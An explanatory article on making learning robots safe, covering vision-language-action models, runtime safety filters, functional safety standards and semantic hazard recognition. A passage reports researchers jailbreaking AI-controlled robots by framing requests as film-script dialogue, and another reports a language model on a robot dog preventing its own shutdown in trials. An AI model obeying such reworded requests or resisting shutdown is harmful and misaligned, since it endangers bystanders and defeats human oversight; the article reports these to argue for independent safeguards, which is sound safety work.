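# Learning agents on robots and edge devices: safety and explainability

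## What a learning robot is and where its computing runs

A learning robot is a machine whose movements come from a model trained on examples rather than from a program written step by step. Most robots at work still repeat narrow sequences. The newer kind takes an instruction in ordinary words, films the scene and computes its movements as it goes. Companies have begun to run it on car-factory lines and in heavy machinery. *Physical AI* (2026), a book-length survey from Shanghai AI Laboratory, places such machines in a wider class of artificial systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback, though it notes that the field has not settled on a definition.

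People who build and study learning robots disagree about how to make them safe. Some want safeguards outside the model. Others want to train the model to recognise danger, require explanations that a person can check, or control where and how the robots are deployed. Much of the disagreement stems from engineering facts about how a camera image becomes a movement, what can change the model after delivery, and which computer runs it.

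An agent is a system that senses its surroundings, chooses actions toward a goal and carries them out without a person directing each step. Its policy is the function that turns what it senses into its next action. In the robots discussed here, the policy is usually a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a single neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. An edge device is a computer located where the data arise and the action happens, such as the one inside a robot. Computing "on board" means computing on the robot's own hardware, with no network connection needed.

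An invented home robot can illustrate the terms. It has two arms, a few cameras and a wheeled base, and its owner has asked it to bring the kettle from the counter to the table. The kettle holds a litre of water that boiled a minute ago. The table is four metres from the counter, and a small child sometimes crosses the floor between them. Each of the robot's main parts has a counterpart in systems that companies offered to partners or testers in 2026.

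### From camera image to movement

In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) find that all modern VLAs have an image encoder, a language backbone and an action decoder.

The image encoder cuts each camera frame into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Developers usually start with an encoder already trained on a very large collection of captioned pictures, and they change it little or not at all during robot training. Because of the captions, a patch that shows the kettle yields numbers close to those for the word "kettle". Later components can't respond to anything the encoder leaves out of these numbers, such as a wisp of steam.

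The language backbone is a large language model of the kind behind chatbots. A small adapter converts the image numbers into the format the backbone uses for words, and the backbone processes them together with the instruction. Many systems also feed in proprioception, the robot's measurements of its own body, such as joint angles and gripper position. The backbone retains knowledge from the text it was trained on, such as that kettles tend to be hot. Li and colleagues credit the backbone with much of the VLA's ability to cope with new objects and instructions. They add that it also has the known weaknesses of language models, including jailbreaks, which are commands worded to get around a system's rules.

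The action decoder turns the backbone's output into motor commands, and developers build it in one of three ways. A token-based decoder sorts each movement into numbered bins and outputs one bin at a time, the way a chatbot outputs words. This gets slow when the robot has many joints. A regression decoder outputs all the numbers for a movement in a single pass. A flow-matching decoder starts from random numbers and shifts them in a few steps toward a plausible movement. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose robot models, uses flow matching in its π0 model for fast, dexterous work.

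Whatever the design, the decoder often outputs a chunk, a sequence of $H$ future actions computed from a single observation. Chunks make the motion smoother and let the robot move without running a large network before every small movement. But if $H$ is 50 and the robot performs 50 actions a second, it moves for a full second based on one observation of the kitchen, unless its engineers have it stop the chunk early and compute a new one. A child can cover a metre in that time. Each output from Physical Intelligence's models covers only the next fraction of a second, according to Modal (2026), the cloud company that hosts them.

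Some robots have a second model that directs the VLA. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes this arrangement in Google DeepMind's July 2026 model family. A reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, talks to people, plans the steps, directs the VLA and tracks progress over tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. Google DeepMind (2026) built it on the general-purpose Gemini 3.5 Flash. It accepts text, images, video and audio, and outputs only text. In the kettle robot, one network might therefore write "pick up the kettle by the handle" while another moves the wrist, so a safety rule that holds in the planner does not automatically hold in the network that controls the arm.

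### What the training objective rewards

Engineers write the policy as a conditional distribution:

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at time step $t$, $l$ is the instruction in words, and $o_{\le t}$ is all observations up to that moment. Each observation includes camera images $v_t$ and, in many systems, body measurements $s_t$. The letter $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The bar means "given". The whole expression is the probability of each possible action, given what the robot has sensed and what someone has asked for. In the same kitchen, the probabilities might be 60% for a grasp from the left and 40% for a grasp from the right.

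The formula contains observations, which roboticists distinguish from the true state of the world. The temperature of the water, for example, is part of the state, but a camera does not measure it. The policy can account for the heat only through clues such as steam or the position of a switch, or through the wording of the instruction.

Most VLAs learn by imitation, which the field calls behaviour cloning. People steer robots through tasks by remote control, the system records what they do, and training adjusts $\theta$ to make the recorded actions more probable. Written out as an average over $N$ demonstrations, the objective that Li and colleagues describe is

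$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log \pi_\theta\big(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,\le t},\, l_i\big)$$

Demonstration $i$ pairs an instruction $l_i$ with a recording of $T_i$ steps. At step $t$, the demonstrator took the action $a_{i,t}$, and $o_{i,\le t}$ is everything the robot had observed by then. The inner sum adds up the steps of one recording, and the outer sum, divided by $N$, averages over all the recordings. Training lowers the loss $L$. A step adds about 0.1 to the loss if the policy gave the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01.

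This expression has no term for harm. It penalises tipping the kettle too far and setting it down slightly off-centre equally if both are equally far, in probability, from what the demonstrator did. The average covers only the demonstrations, so the objective does not directly constrain behaviour in kitchens unlike the recorded ones. Developers also add other kinds of training. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence published a method that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. Its stated aims were a higher success rate and more work per hour, which are worthwhile but separate from avoiding harm.

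Training follows a fixed order, starting with pretraining on pictures and text from the web, which gives the encoder and backbone their general knowledge. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, then teaches movement. Li and colleagues cite one widely used collection, Open X-Embodiment, with about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot from 21 institutions. A last round of fine-tuning, which can be very small, fits the model to one robot and its tasks. Parada reports that Google DeepMind adapts its on-board model to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

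The results of such quick adaptation vary widely. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for that system, reports that the success rate on a robot called SO101 rose from 6.7% to 53.3% as the developers added hours of data per task. On another robot, the Dexmate, it rose from 24.4% to 75.6%. The previous version reached at most 6.7% and 33.3% on the same robots, so the progress is large, but a quarter to almost half of the attempts still failed. The training data may also lack rare hazards, since 200 demonstrations of carrying a kettle may well include no spill and no running child.

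### Four things called learning

People use the word "learning" for four processes in a deployed robot, and each leaves a tester with a different problem.

The simplest option is to do all the training before delivery. Engineers fine-tune the model, freeze its weights and ship the robot. The kettle robot will meet situations nobody foresaw, but the function that maps its observations to actions will still be the one its maker tested.

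Maker updates replace the weights from time to time. Robots in service, called the fleet, send back recordings, and engineers train a new version on them and send it to the robots. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a hosted service, still in beta, whose customers run a small version of this loop themselves. They collect demonstrations, train a model, test it on the robot, and use its failures to decide what to record next. Almond, a robot maker in San Francisco, repeated the loop for four days to train a model that its two-armed robot uses to smooth the edges of spacers for its own assembly. A maker can test each new version before release, but any fault the tests miss reaches the whole fleet at about the same time.

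Runtime learning changes the weights on the robot while it is in service. After the handle slips once, the kettle robot would adjust its grip, and its policy would then differ from the one the maker tested and from that of every other robot in the fleet. Physical Intelligence published research in March 2026 on fast online reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns from trials as they happen. The method speeds up precise tasks with a few hours of data. Separate experiments are needed to find out whether a robot can learn this way and stay safe.

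Memory changes behaviour while the weights stay fixed. Also in March 2026, Physical Intelligence described a VLA with short-term and long-term memory that handles tasks longer than ten minutes. In the notation above, memory enters through $o_{\le t}$ and does not change $\theta$. A kettle robot with a stored record that its owner likes the kettle by her left hand will act differently from an identical robot without that record. A tester who has checked the weights has therefore not checked every behaviour, because the growing stored record is also an input.

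The commercial products of 2026 that are clearly documented in public rely mainly on training before delivery and on updates from the maker. Google DeepMind's on-board model learns new skills through fine-tuning before use. Physical Intelligence fine-tunes customers' models on its own infrastructure and plans to keep moving the service to newer base models. It lists its work on online learning and memory as research. These examples are not a full survey of robots on sale, and access to both companies' models is limited. Google DeepMind restricts its vision-language-action models (VLAs) to partners and selected testers, and Physical Intelligence has a waiting list.

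### On board, on a nearby server or in the cloud

A VLA needs a fairly powerful processor, and the processor does not have to travel with the robot.

Google DeepMind built Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 to run on the robot itself, for uses that cannot tolerate network delay or have no internet. It takes text, images and proprioception and outputs movements as numbers. Google DeepMind describes it as competitive with larger models on tasks that resemble its training data, but weaker on unfamiliar tasks and on robots with many independently moving joints. The company evaluated it mainly on two-armed robots that stand in place and puts the risks of mobile robots outside the model's current scope, which would exclude the kettle robot because it drives across a kitchen.

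Published timing figures for such systems are old and do not quite agree. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On-Device*, which covers the 2025 version, gives 250 milliseconds for the full cycle from perception to action. The Cognitive Revolution's *Gemini Robotics*, which covers the first cloud-linked version, gives the same figure for how often a reasoning model in the cloud updated its plans. The figure is still useful as an order of magnitude. A robot rolling at half a metre per second covers 12.5 centimetres in that time.

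With cloud computing, the robot sends its images and body measurements to a data centre and receives movement commands in return. Physical Intelligence offers its newest models this way, and most of the early customers it features, from Japan to Switzerland, ran their robots through its hosted service. Some had trouble with network connectivity. Action chunks help cover the delay because the robot can carry out one chunk while waiting for the next, but only until the current chunk ends.

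Parada (2026) announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. The model probably runs on cloud servers, but this claim rests on press accounts. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, relaying a report by Ars Technica, places it there and mentions the resulting delay. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, doesn't say where the model runs. The performance figures come from the company. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026), Google DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 laboratory tasks and reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than before, depending on the task. In a pilot at two Mercedes-Benz plants, a humanoid robot sorted metal brackets into trays with 96% success.

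A robot's model can also run on a computer in the same building, a middle option between the robot itself and the cloud. Physical Intelligence has released the weights and code of π0, so anyone can run that model on their own machine. For RoboCasa's *openpi*, a copy of the code adapted for a simulation benchmark, the recommended graphics processor has at least 8 gigabytes of memory for running the model and at least 80 for training it. A good gaming computer meets the lower figure and could control the kettle robot over the home's wireless network, though this is an inference from the software requirements, not a description of a product. The tenfold difference in memory also partly explains why running a policy on board is more common than training one there.

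| | On board | Nearby server | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | π0 on a local computer | Physical Intelligence's hosted service; Gemini Robotics 2.5, by press accounts |
| Access in 2026 | Selected testers | Anyone, with public code and weights | Waiting list for the former, robotics partners for the latter |
| Connection the policy needs | None | Local network | Internet |
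| How a new version arrives | Someone installs it on the robot | Someone installs it on the server | The maker can replace it in the data centre |

Designers can also split the work by running the planner in the cloud and the VLA on the robot. In an internet outage, a kettle robot built this way would lose its planner but could still move its arms. Whether that is better or worse than losing both depends on what the planner was meant to prevent.

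### What changes when the output is a movement

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) can cause physical harm that may be irreversible, so correcting a mistake afterward comes too late. Li and colleagues put this first among the differences between VLAs and text-only models. A company that runs a chatbot can hold back an answer until a filter has checked it, and the reader can ignore a bad answer, but neither is possible once a robot has tipped over a kettle.

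The same physics limits how long a robot has to react, so a slower, more careful model is not always safer. A kettle that slips from a gripper 90 centimetres above the floor lands in about 0.43 seconds, enough time for one full 250-millisecond cycle and most of another. Li and colleagues warn that even a correct safety check can be worthless if it adds too much delay.

If a robot's connection is unreliable, it can stop receiving commands in the middle of a physical task, a problem that a chatbot does not have. If the link fails while the robot is pouring water from a kettle and the arm freezes, the water keeps running. Engineers have to decide in advance what the robot does when the commands stop, and the right response depends on whether the gripper is empty, holding a full kettle, or holding a kettle above somebody's lap.

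Robots in homes also face a lot of distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. Performance can vary sharply even between tasks that look alike to a person. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports Google DeepMind's own figures for one humanoid, which unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in in only 36%. The factory pilot is more encouraging. Infobae quotes Jeff Cardenas, head of the robot's manufacturer Apptronik, as saying that the models moved from laboratory to plant with very little loss. However, Cardenas has a commercial interest in the robot, and a production line is far more regular than a kitchen. Even the 96% success rate would be too low for a home. At that rate, a robot that carried a kettle four times a day would fail about once a week, and Google DeepMind's Kanishka Rao,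 cited by UA.News, expects the last 4% to be hard to close.

Small errors also add up over a long task. Suppose a job takes 300 decisions and each is right 99.9% of the time. If the errors are independent and the robot repairs none of them, it completes the job correctly about 74% of the time. Real systems repair some errors, so their success rate should be higher. But an error can also put the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, which makes its next decision less reliable.

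Robots also have fewer people watching them outside the laboratory, where an engineer stands near the stop button. Actor, one of Physical Intelligence's partners, already runs a wheel loader in a commercial job in Utah with no operator inside the machine. The owner of the kettle robot asked it to fetch the kettle so they wouldn't have to, and may be in the next room when the child walks in.

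## The view that safety must not depend on the learned model

When the kettle robot's owner is in the next room, the robot itself has to stop its arm before it reaches the child. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Fazl Barez (2026), a principal investigator at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argues that this decision should not rest with the AI model. He wants "safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right". His two examples are zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake for when the AI fails.

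Part of his case rests on experiments in which he and colleagues in the United States tried to talk AI-controlled robots into dangerous acts using only text. The robots refused blunt commands, such as an order to hit someone, but stopped refusing when the researchers presented a request as dialogue for a film script. A commercial robot dog then picked out crowds as good places for an explosive device. The article is an opinion piece and gives no success rates, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often. Even so, a model that refuses an order in one wording and obeys it in another is a poor means of deciding where a robot arm may move.

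The rest of Barez's argument concerns where robots work. Factory robots became acceptable because engineers knew the path of the arm and could put a cage or a laser tripwire around it. A robot that works out its plan on the spot has no path that engineers can know in advance, and a kitchen has none of the lanes and traffic lights that make a self-driving car's surroundings fairly predictable. The zones Barez proposes would serve the same purpose as a cage but move with the person.

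### What a failure rate promises

Functional safety engineers have required for decades that safety not depend on a complex controller. They set a maximum failure rate for each safety function, such as cutting a motor's power when somebody opens a gate, and must show that the equipment meets it. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, and ISO 13849 covers the control systems of machines. The safety-related part must either work correctly or fail in a predictable, safe way. The rest of the machine can be much less reliable, provided it cannot interfere with that part.

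Engineers choose the rate by estimating the risk of a hazard with no protection in place and comparing it with the risk they can tolerate. The larger the gap, the more reliable the safety function has to be. ISO 13849 has five performance levels (PL), from a to e, and IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SIL). The PL figures below come from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*. The SIL column applies to functions that work continuously or often.

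| Dangerous failures per hour | ISO 13849 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | PL a | No equivalent |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | PL b | SIL 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | PL c | SIL 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | PL d | SIL 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | PL e | SIL 3 |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | No equivalent | SIL 4 |

At the weak end of PL d, a safety function fails dangerously once in a million hours on average, or about once every 114 years for a robot running continuously. In a fleet of 10,000 such robots, that would be one failure about every four days. A failure injures someone only if a person is in the way at that moment, but the frequency of failures across a fleet is why engineers care about the difference between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷ per hour.

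A learned policy fits badly into this scheme. Keyence's *PL Parameters*, a sensor maker's guide, lists what goes into a performance level: the structure of the safety circuit, the average time until its parts fail dangerously, the share of failures that self-checks detect, and the protection against one event disabling several parts at once. None of these measures whether a neural network's outputs are correct. Testing alone is hardly practical either. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, a maker would need about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, and would have to start again whenever the weights changed.

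Mathematical proof is the other way to check a network, but it has not scaled. Bianchi, Castellini and colleagues (2024), in *Developing safe and explainable autonomous agents*, note that checking a safety property of a neural network is NP-complete in the worst case, so no known method stays fast on all large networks. They checked 300 trained policies for steering an endoscope through a simulated colon, to see whether each would keep the instrument from touching the wall in any of four directions. Three passed, all from a training method that penalised contact. Such checks can help pick a policy for one narrow task. A VLA such as OpenVLA has seven billion parameters, and because it takes instructions in free text, nobody can write down everything it should be checked for.

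### A trusted controller in reserve

If engineers cannot verify the learned controller, they can put a verified one beside it. This design, called the Simplex architecture, is a form of runtime assurance. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for trying out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while a system is running. A robot maker does similar things with each new version of a VLA.

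Simplex has three parts. A high-performance controller, here the VLA, performs the robot's task without any guarantee of safety. A simple, trusted controller performs a basic action that engineers can analyse, such as braking. A monitor checks the robot's state many times a second and selects which controller runs.

Engineers have to design a rule for each system that sets when the monitor switches from the VLA to the trusted controller. The switch must happen before the robot leaves the safe set, which contains the positions, speeds and distances that count as safe. A robot 20 centimetres from a child and moving towards the child at 1.5 metres per second has not touched anybody, but no controller can stop it in time. Engineers therefore work out a smaller set, $R$, of states from which the trusted controller can still keep the robot safe. The VLA controls the robot only while every state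 the robot could reach before the next check is inside $R$.

For a robot driving straight at a person who is standing still, $R$ follows from school physics. The robot moves at speed $v$, can brake at rate $b$, and has a delay $\tau$ between the moment the person comes into view and the moment the brakes act. It needs a gap of at least

$$D = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

A robot moving at 1.5 m/s and braking at 3 m/s² travels 0.375 m while it brakes. A delay of 0.1 seconds before braking adds 0.15 m, for a total of 0.525 m. A delay of 0.5 seconds adds 0.75 m, for a total of 1.125 m, two thirds of which is due to the delay. Cutting the delay from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds would shorten the stopping distance by 60 cm, compared with 19 cm for brakes twice as strong.

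If the person is also walking toward the robot at 1 m/s, they cover another 0.6 m before it stops in the fast case and 1 m in the slow case. The slow robot then has to start reacting when the person is more than two metres away, so in a small kitchen it would spend much of the day standing still.

Simplex usually causes that loss of usefulness. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out that how much the learned controller is allowed to do depends on how tightly engineers can calculate the region in which the trusted controller is sure to recover. A cautious estimate makes the monitor switch early and often. Their design carries several trusted controllers, works out on the robot which region applies in the current context, and switches among those controllers during a recovery.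 In their tests, it stayed safe when they injected faults. It also protected a system whose main controller had learned by behaviour cloning, as most VLAs do. In classical Simplex, the safety layer only supervises the learned one. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) lets the two layers exchange information in both directions and proves that the original guarantees still hold under stated assumptions.

In return, makers get what *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a draft paper, calls separation. The safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe, depends on the gate that checks actions, not on the model that proposes them. A maker could then retrain the VLA every month without repeating the argument. The paper warns that a widely used way of certifying such gates fails to preserve this separation.

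Engineers can easily make a safety argument depend on the learned model by accident. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses tests before deployment to set the thresholds for the runtime monitor. If engineers choose those thresholds by studying the mistakes of one version of a policy, the next version may make different mistakes, and the safety argument would then depend on the model.

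### Changing an action as little as possible

A shield works on single actions, so it can correct one wrong movement without handing the whole robot to a backup controller. Engineers write rules, often in a logic that can express order in time, and software blocks or replaces any proposed action that would break one. For the kettle robot, one rule might be that the gripper never opens unless the kettle's base is resting on a surface. Bianchi and colleagues have used logical rules to shield a planning program, but they admit that writing the rules by hand gets tedious and error-prone in realistic settings.

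Yes-or-no rules suit events such as opening a gripper. For continuous motion, engineers mostly use a control barrier function, written $h(x)$, where $x$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings. The function is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The distance to the nearest person minus half a metre is a simple example. The filter allows an action $u$ only if

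$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ would change under that action, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineers choose. Far from the edge, $h$ is large and the robot may approach the edge quickly. The permitted speed of approach decreases as $h$ shrinks, and at the edge $h$ may not fall any further. A robot that starts inside the safe set therefore stays inside it, as long as $h$ describes the real scene and the motors can carry out the permitted action.

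Many actions usually satisfy the inequality, and the filter picks the one closest to what the VLA proposed:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{VLA}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

This is a quadratic program, a small optimisation that standard software solves in milliseconds. When the VLA's action is already safe, the solution is that action, unchanged.

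With $h = d - 0.5$ for a person $d$ metres away, and $\alpha$ equal to 1 per second, the inequality limits the robot's speed toward the person to $d - 0.5$ metres per second. If a VLA commands 1.5 m/s toward the person, the filter leaves the command unchanged until the robot is 2 m away. The limit falls to 0.5 m/s at 1 m and to zero at 0.5 m. The filter restricts only motion toward the person, so the robot can still move past.

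The value of $\alpha$ has to be small enough for the robot's brakes. With $\alpha = 1$, the robot in this example never has to brake harder than 1.5 m/s². With $\alpha = 2$, it keeps full speed until it is 1.25 m from the person, then needs its full braking of 3 m/s². With $\alpha = 4$, it would need 6 m/s², which its brakes can't deliver, so it would come within half a metre of the person even though the inequality is mathematically sound.

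A person walking toward the robot at 1 m/s uses up part of the allowance. With $\alpha$ at 1, the robot has to stand still at 1.5 m and back away at anything closer. If a cupboard behind it blocks its retreat, it has no permitted action, and engineers have to decide beforehand what it should do in that case. Jäger and colleagues name another drawback of safety filters, chattering, in which the corrections switch rapidly back and forth.

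### Measured results on robots driven by VLAs

Three research groups have added such filters to π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, and tested them on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark with everyday objects beside the robot's target or in its path.

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark, which has 32 scenarios with 50 runs of each. Their filter, AEGIS, uses a separate vision-language model to identify the one object most likely to be hit. Software then locates that object with depth cameras, encloses it and the robot's hand in ellipsoids, and keeps the ellipsoids apart. The optimisation takes about a third of a millisecond per step.

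AEGIS protects only the robot's hand, and its designers left moving obstacles to later work. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added obstacles that cross the scene in 1.5 seconds, and compared a filter that fixes the obstacle's position at the start with one that updates all positions 20 times a second. The updating filter takes 49 milliseconds per step, just under its 50-millisecond limit, but it ran on a workstation with two large graphics processors, which few robots could carry.

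In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) protect the whole arm and whatever it holds. Their software maps all occupied space around the robot and solves Poisson's equation over the free space, which gives a smooth $h$ that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in the free space. With a fine grid everywhere, each update took 262 milliseconds, long enough for the robot in the stopping example to travel 39 centimetres. Using the fine grid only near the task cut the update time to 8.5 milliseconds.

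| Test | Filter | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, still obstacles | None | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| | AEGIS | 68.9% | 67.5% |
| Park and colleagues, moving obstacles | None | 23.8% | 69.4% |
| | Obstacle fixed at the start | 29.3% | 63.5% |
| | Updated at every step | 73.1% | 69.1% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, still obstacles | None | 23.1% | 49.1% |
| | AEGIS, run again | 73.0% | 68.1% |
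| | Whole arm and held object | 91.2% | 55.5% |

The rows for Park and colleagues are plain averages over their four task groups. The papers use different scoring rules, so only results from the same test can be compared fairly.

All the filters that had the obstacles' locations prevented most of the collisions, and on average they reduced task completion little or not at all. Hu and colleagues explain that completion can even rise with a filter because an unfiltered arm knocks over objects, which then hide the target. But completion fell on some kinds of task. The filter of Wilkinson and colleagues cut it from 49.5% to 39.0% on tasks where the target object varied, and AEGIS cut it from 54.3% to 46.3% on long tasks. Hu and colleagues attribute such failures to distribution shift, because the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in training, from which the policy may behave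 erratically and never get back to the task.

Robots using AEGIS still fall far short of functional safety. They collided in 31% of runs on SafeLIBERO, and a run lasts at most 27.5 seconds, so they had more than 40 collisions per hour of motion. These were bumps against milk cartons in a test designed to cause them, and the rate doesn't predict how often a robot would collide in a kitchen. But PL d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. Hu and colleagues blame most of the remaining collisions on perception errors, such as naming the wrong obstacle or underestimating its size, and some on parts of the arm that the filter doesn't cover.

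There is less evidence from physical robots. Wilkinson and colleagues trained π0.5 on 430 demonstrations of putting a banana in a bowl, none with obstacles, and ran it on a real arm while a person and a ball kept entering the workspace. The filter checked the motion 150 times a second, while the VLA produced ten new plans a second, and $h$ stayed positive throughout the trial they show. Hu and colleagues also have videos of real robots. Neither group reports collision rates over many real-robot trials.

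### Finding the person

A safety filter needs the person's location, and on most robots a neural network supplies it. This seems to me the most serious objection to the view, because the filter that was supposed to work without a learned model still depends on one. Wilkinson and colleagues guarantee safety only if perception never underestimates an obstacle, and the theorem behind AEGIS assumes that the system has identified and outlined the obstacle correctly.

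Park and colleagues go further and use the VLA's internal attention to identify the object the robot is reaching for, so that the filter can exempt it. If the signal is unclear, the filter treats everything as an obstacle. But if the policy is confidently reaching for the wrong object, the filter exempts that object. This is a clever way to make a filter fast, but it gives up the independence that Barez asks for.

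Research comparisons sometimes give safety filters information that a real robot would have to estimate. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) tests a filter that steers a mobile robot around people using only the robot's own sensors. The two rival filters received the person's exact position from the simulator.

One reply is to measure which space is occupied instead of recognising what occupies it. Wilkinson and colleagues do this with laser scanners and stereo cameras, treating any occupied space as an obstacle, whether it contains a child or a chair. But a robot has to touch some things to be useful, so they use a learned object detector to exempt objects such as a banana or a bowl. Safety then depends on the learned model only for these exemptions, but a wrong exemption can still make the safe set include space the robot should avoid.

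The other reply is to build a person detector to functional safety standards. NVIDIA sells a computer and safety software for this, called Halos for Robotics, and says that Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, is building both into its human detection system. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, the head of a humanoid company says that a robot meeting someone in an aisle must first recognise "a human, not a stone pillar", and claims that the company has solved the problem. A detector with one narrow job is easier to test than a VLA. To settle the objection, developers would need to demonstrate a rate of missed people per hour, in homes as well as warehouses, on the same scale as the table of performance levels.

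### Dangers that distance does not capture

Barez's own example of a robot pouring from a kettle poses a problem for his proposal. The kettle's tilt, flow and path are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, and a zone that keeps the arm away from people does not stop water that has already left the spout.

Geometry can handle part of this problem. Wilkinson and colleagues add the surface of a held object to the robot's own outline. Without that addition, the share of collision-free runs fell from 91.2% to 76.7%. For the kettle, engineers could extend the protected zone to the floor below the spout and forbid tilting it more than a few degrees unless a mug stands underneath. The filter would also need to detect whether the kettle is full and hot, and a temperature sensor in the gripper could measure the heat without a learned model. A knife, a bottle of bleach or a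 pan of oil would each need its own rule and perhaps its own sensor.

Researchers have therefore tried filters that follow rules stated in words. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests one on tasks that include stacking blocks in a required order. The filter mostly enforced the order, but it often pushed the gripper into a pose from which the robot could no longer grasp the next block. When two forbidden objects were close together, the arm could swerve away from one and hit the other. Such filters cover more kinds of danger, but they have to be trained, so they lack the independence from learned models that made simpler filters attractive.

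A more modest defence seems better to me. An independent layer can put a hard limit on whatever engineers can express as distance, speed or force, and leave hazards that depend on meaning to some other method. With such a layer, a cleverly worded request can't make a robot strike a child at full speed, though the robot can still scald one.

### Stopping a robot that stands on legs

The simplest emergency stop cuts power to the motors. An arm bolted to a table, with brakes in its joints, then holds still, but a two-legged robot falls over and could hit the person who pressed the button.

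Agility's first solution was a Category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot comes to rest, then cuts the power. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes the aim as a gentle stop without a fall. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* adds that Digit received a safety PLC (a small industrial computer dedicated to safety functions) that meets PL d. According to the company's own *Built for the Real World*, earlier versions had only a remote emergency stop for functional safety.

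Its newer robot, Digit 5, reacts before anyone presses a button. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the robot watches for people and moves out of the way, stops or lowers itself to a seated position. In the company's promotional video, it drops to its knees when someone comes around a corner. A kneeling robot has less far to fall, so it can lose power more safely.

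Kneeling complicates the Simplex idea. The trusted controller was supposed to be simple, but it must keep a heavy machine balanced on the way down, which requires working motors, sensors and software. A PL d rating for the safety computer does not show that the robot kneels equally reliably on a wet floor or while carrying a box. The time it takes to kneel also adds to the stopping distance. Agility has proposed a new ISO standard for robots that must balance actively. Its chief executive, Peggy Johnson, told ITPro's *Can robots work safely alongside humans?* that no humanoid was yet certified to work outside a protected area.

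The model also must not be able to disable the stop function. In 2026, a language model controlling a robot dog prevented its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones, according to Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*. The stop button should therefore connect to separate hardware that controls motor power and accepts no commands or code changes from the computer running the model. On a legged robot, the balancing software that brings the machine safely to the ground should have the same protection.

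## The view that the robot must understand danger

The same motion that pours hot liquid into a mug can scald someone's hand, and engineers can't write a filter rule for every such danger in a home. Google DeepMind's robotics safety researchers, among others, conclude that the robot's own model has to recognise these dangers.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semantic safety" for the many common-sense constraints that nobody could list in full. For example, a robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove, serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy, or carry a full wine glass on its side. A home with 200 kinds of object has 19,900 possible pairs. Even a complete list of the dangerous pairs would not be enough, because the danger also depends on the situation. In one of the paper's examples, cutting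 a table leg with a chainsaw is fine for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler clearing the dining table.

Large models already hold much of this knowledge from the text and pictures they trained on. Sermanet and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old, with questions based on hospital injury reports. Without any safety rules, both models agreed with human judges about 90% of the time. One wrong answer in ten is far too many for a kitchen, but the models reached this accuracy without engineers writing any rules about hazards such as mandoline slicers or wet floors.

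A model with this knowledge could also prevent harm that the robot is not causing. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* shows a Gemini model analysing a video of a child near an electrical outlet. The model identified the risk of electric shock and marked 3.5 seconds as the last moment to intervene. A filter that only checks the robot's own movements would not have detected this risk.

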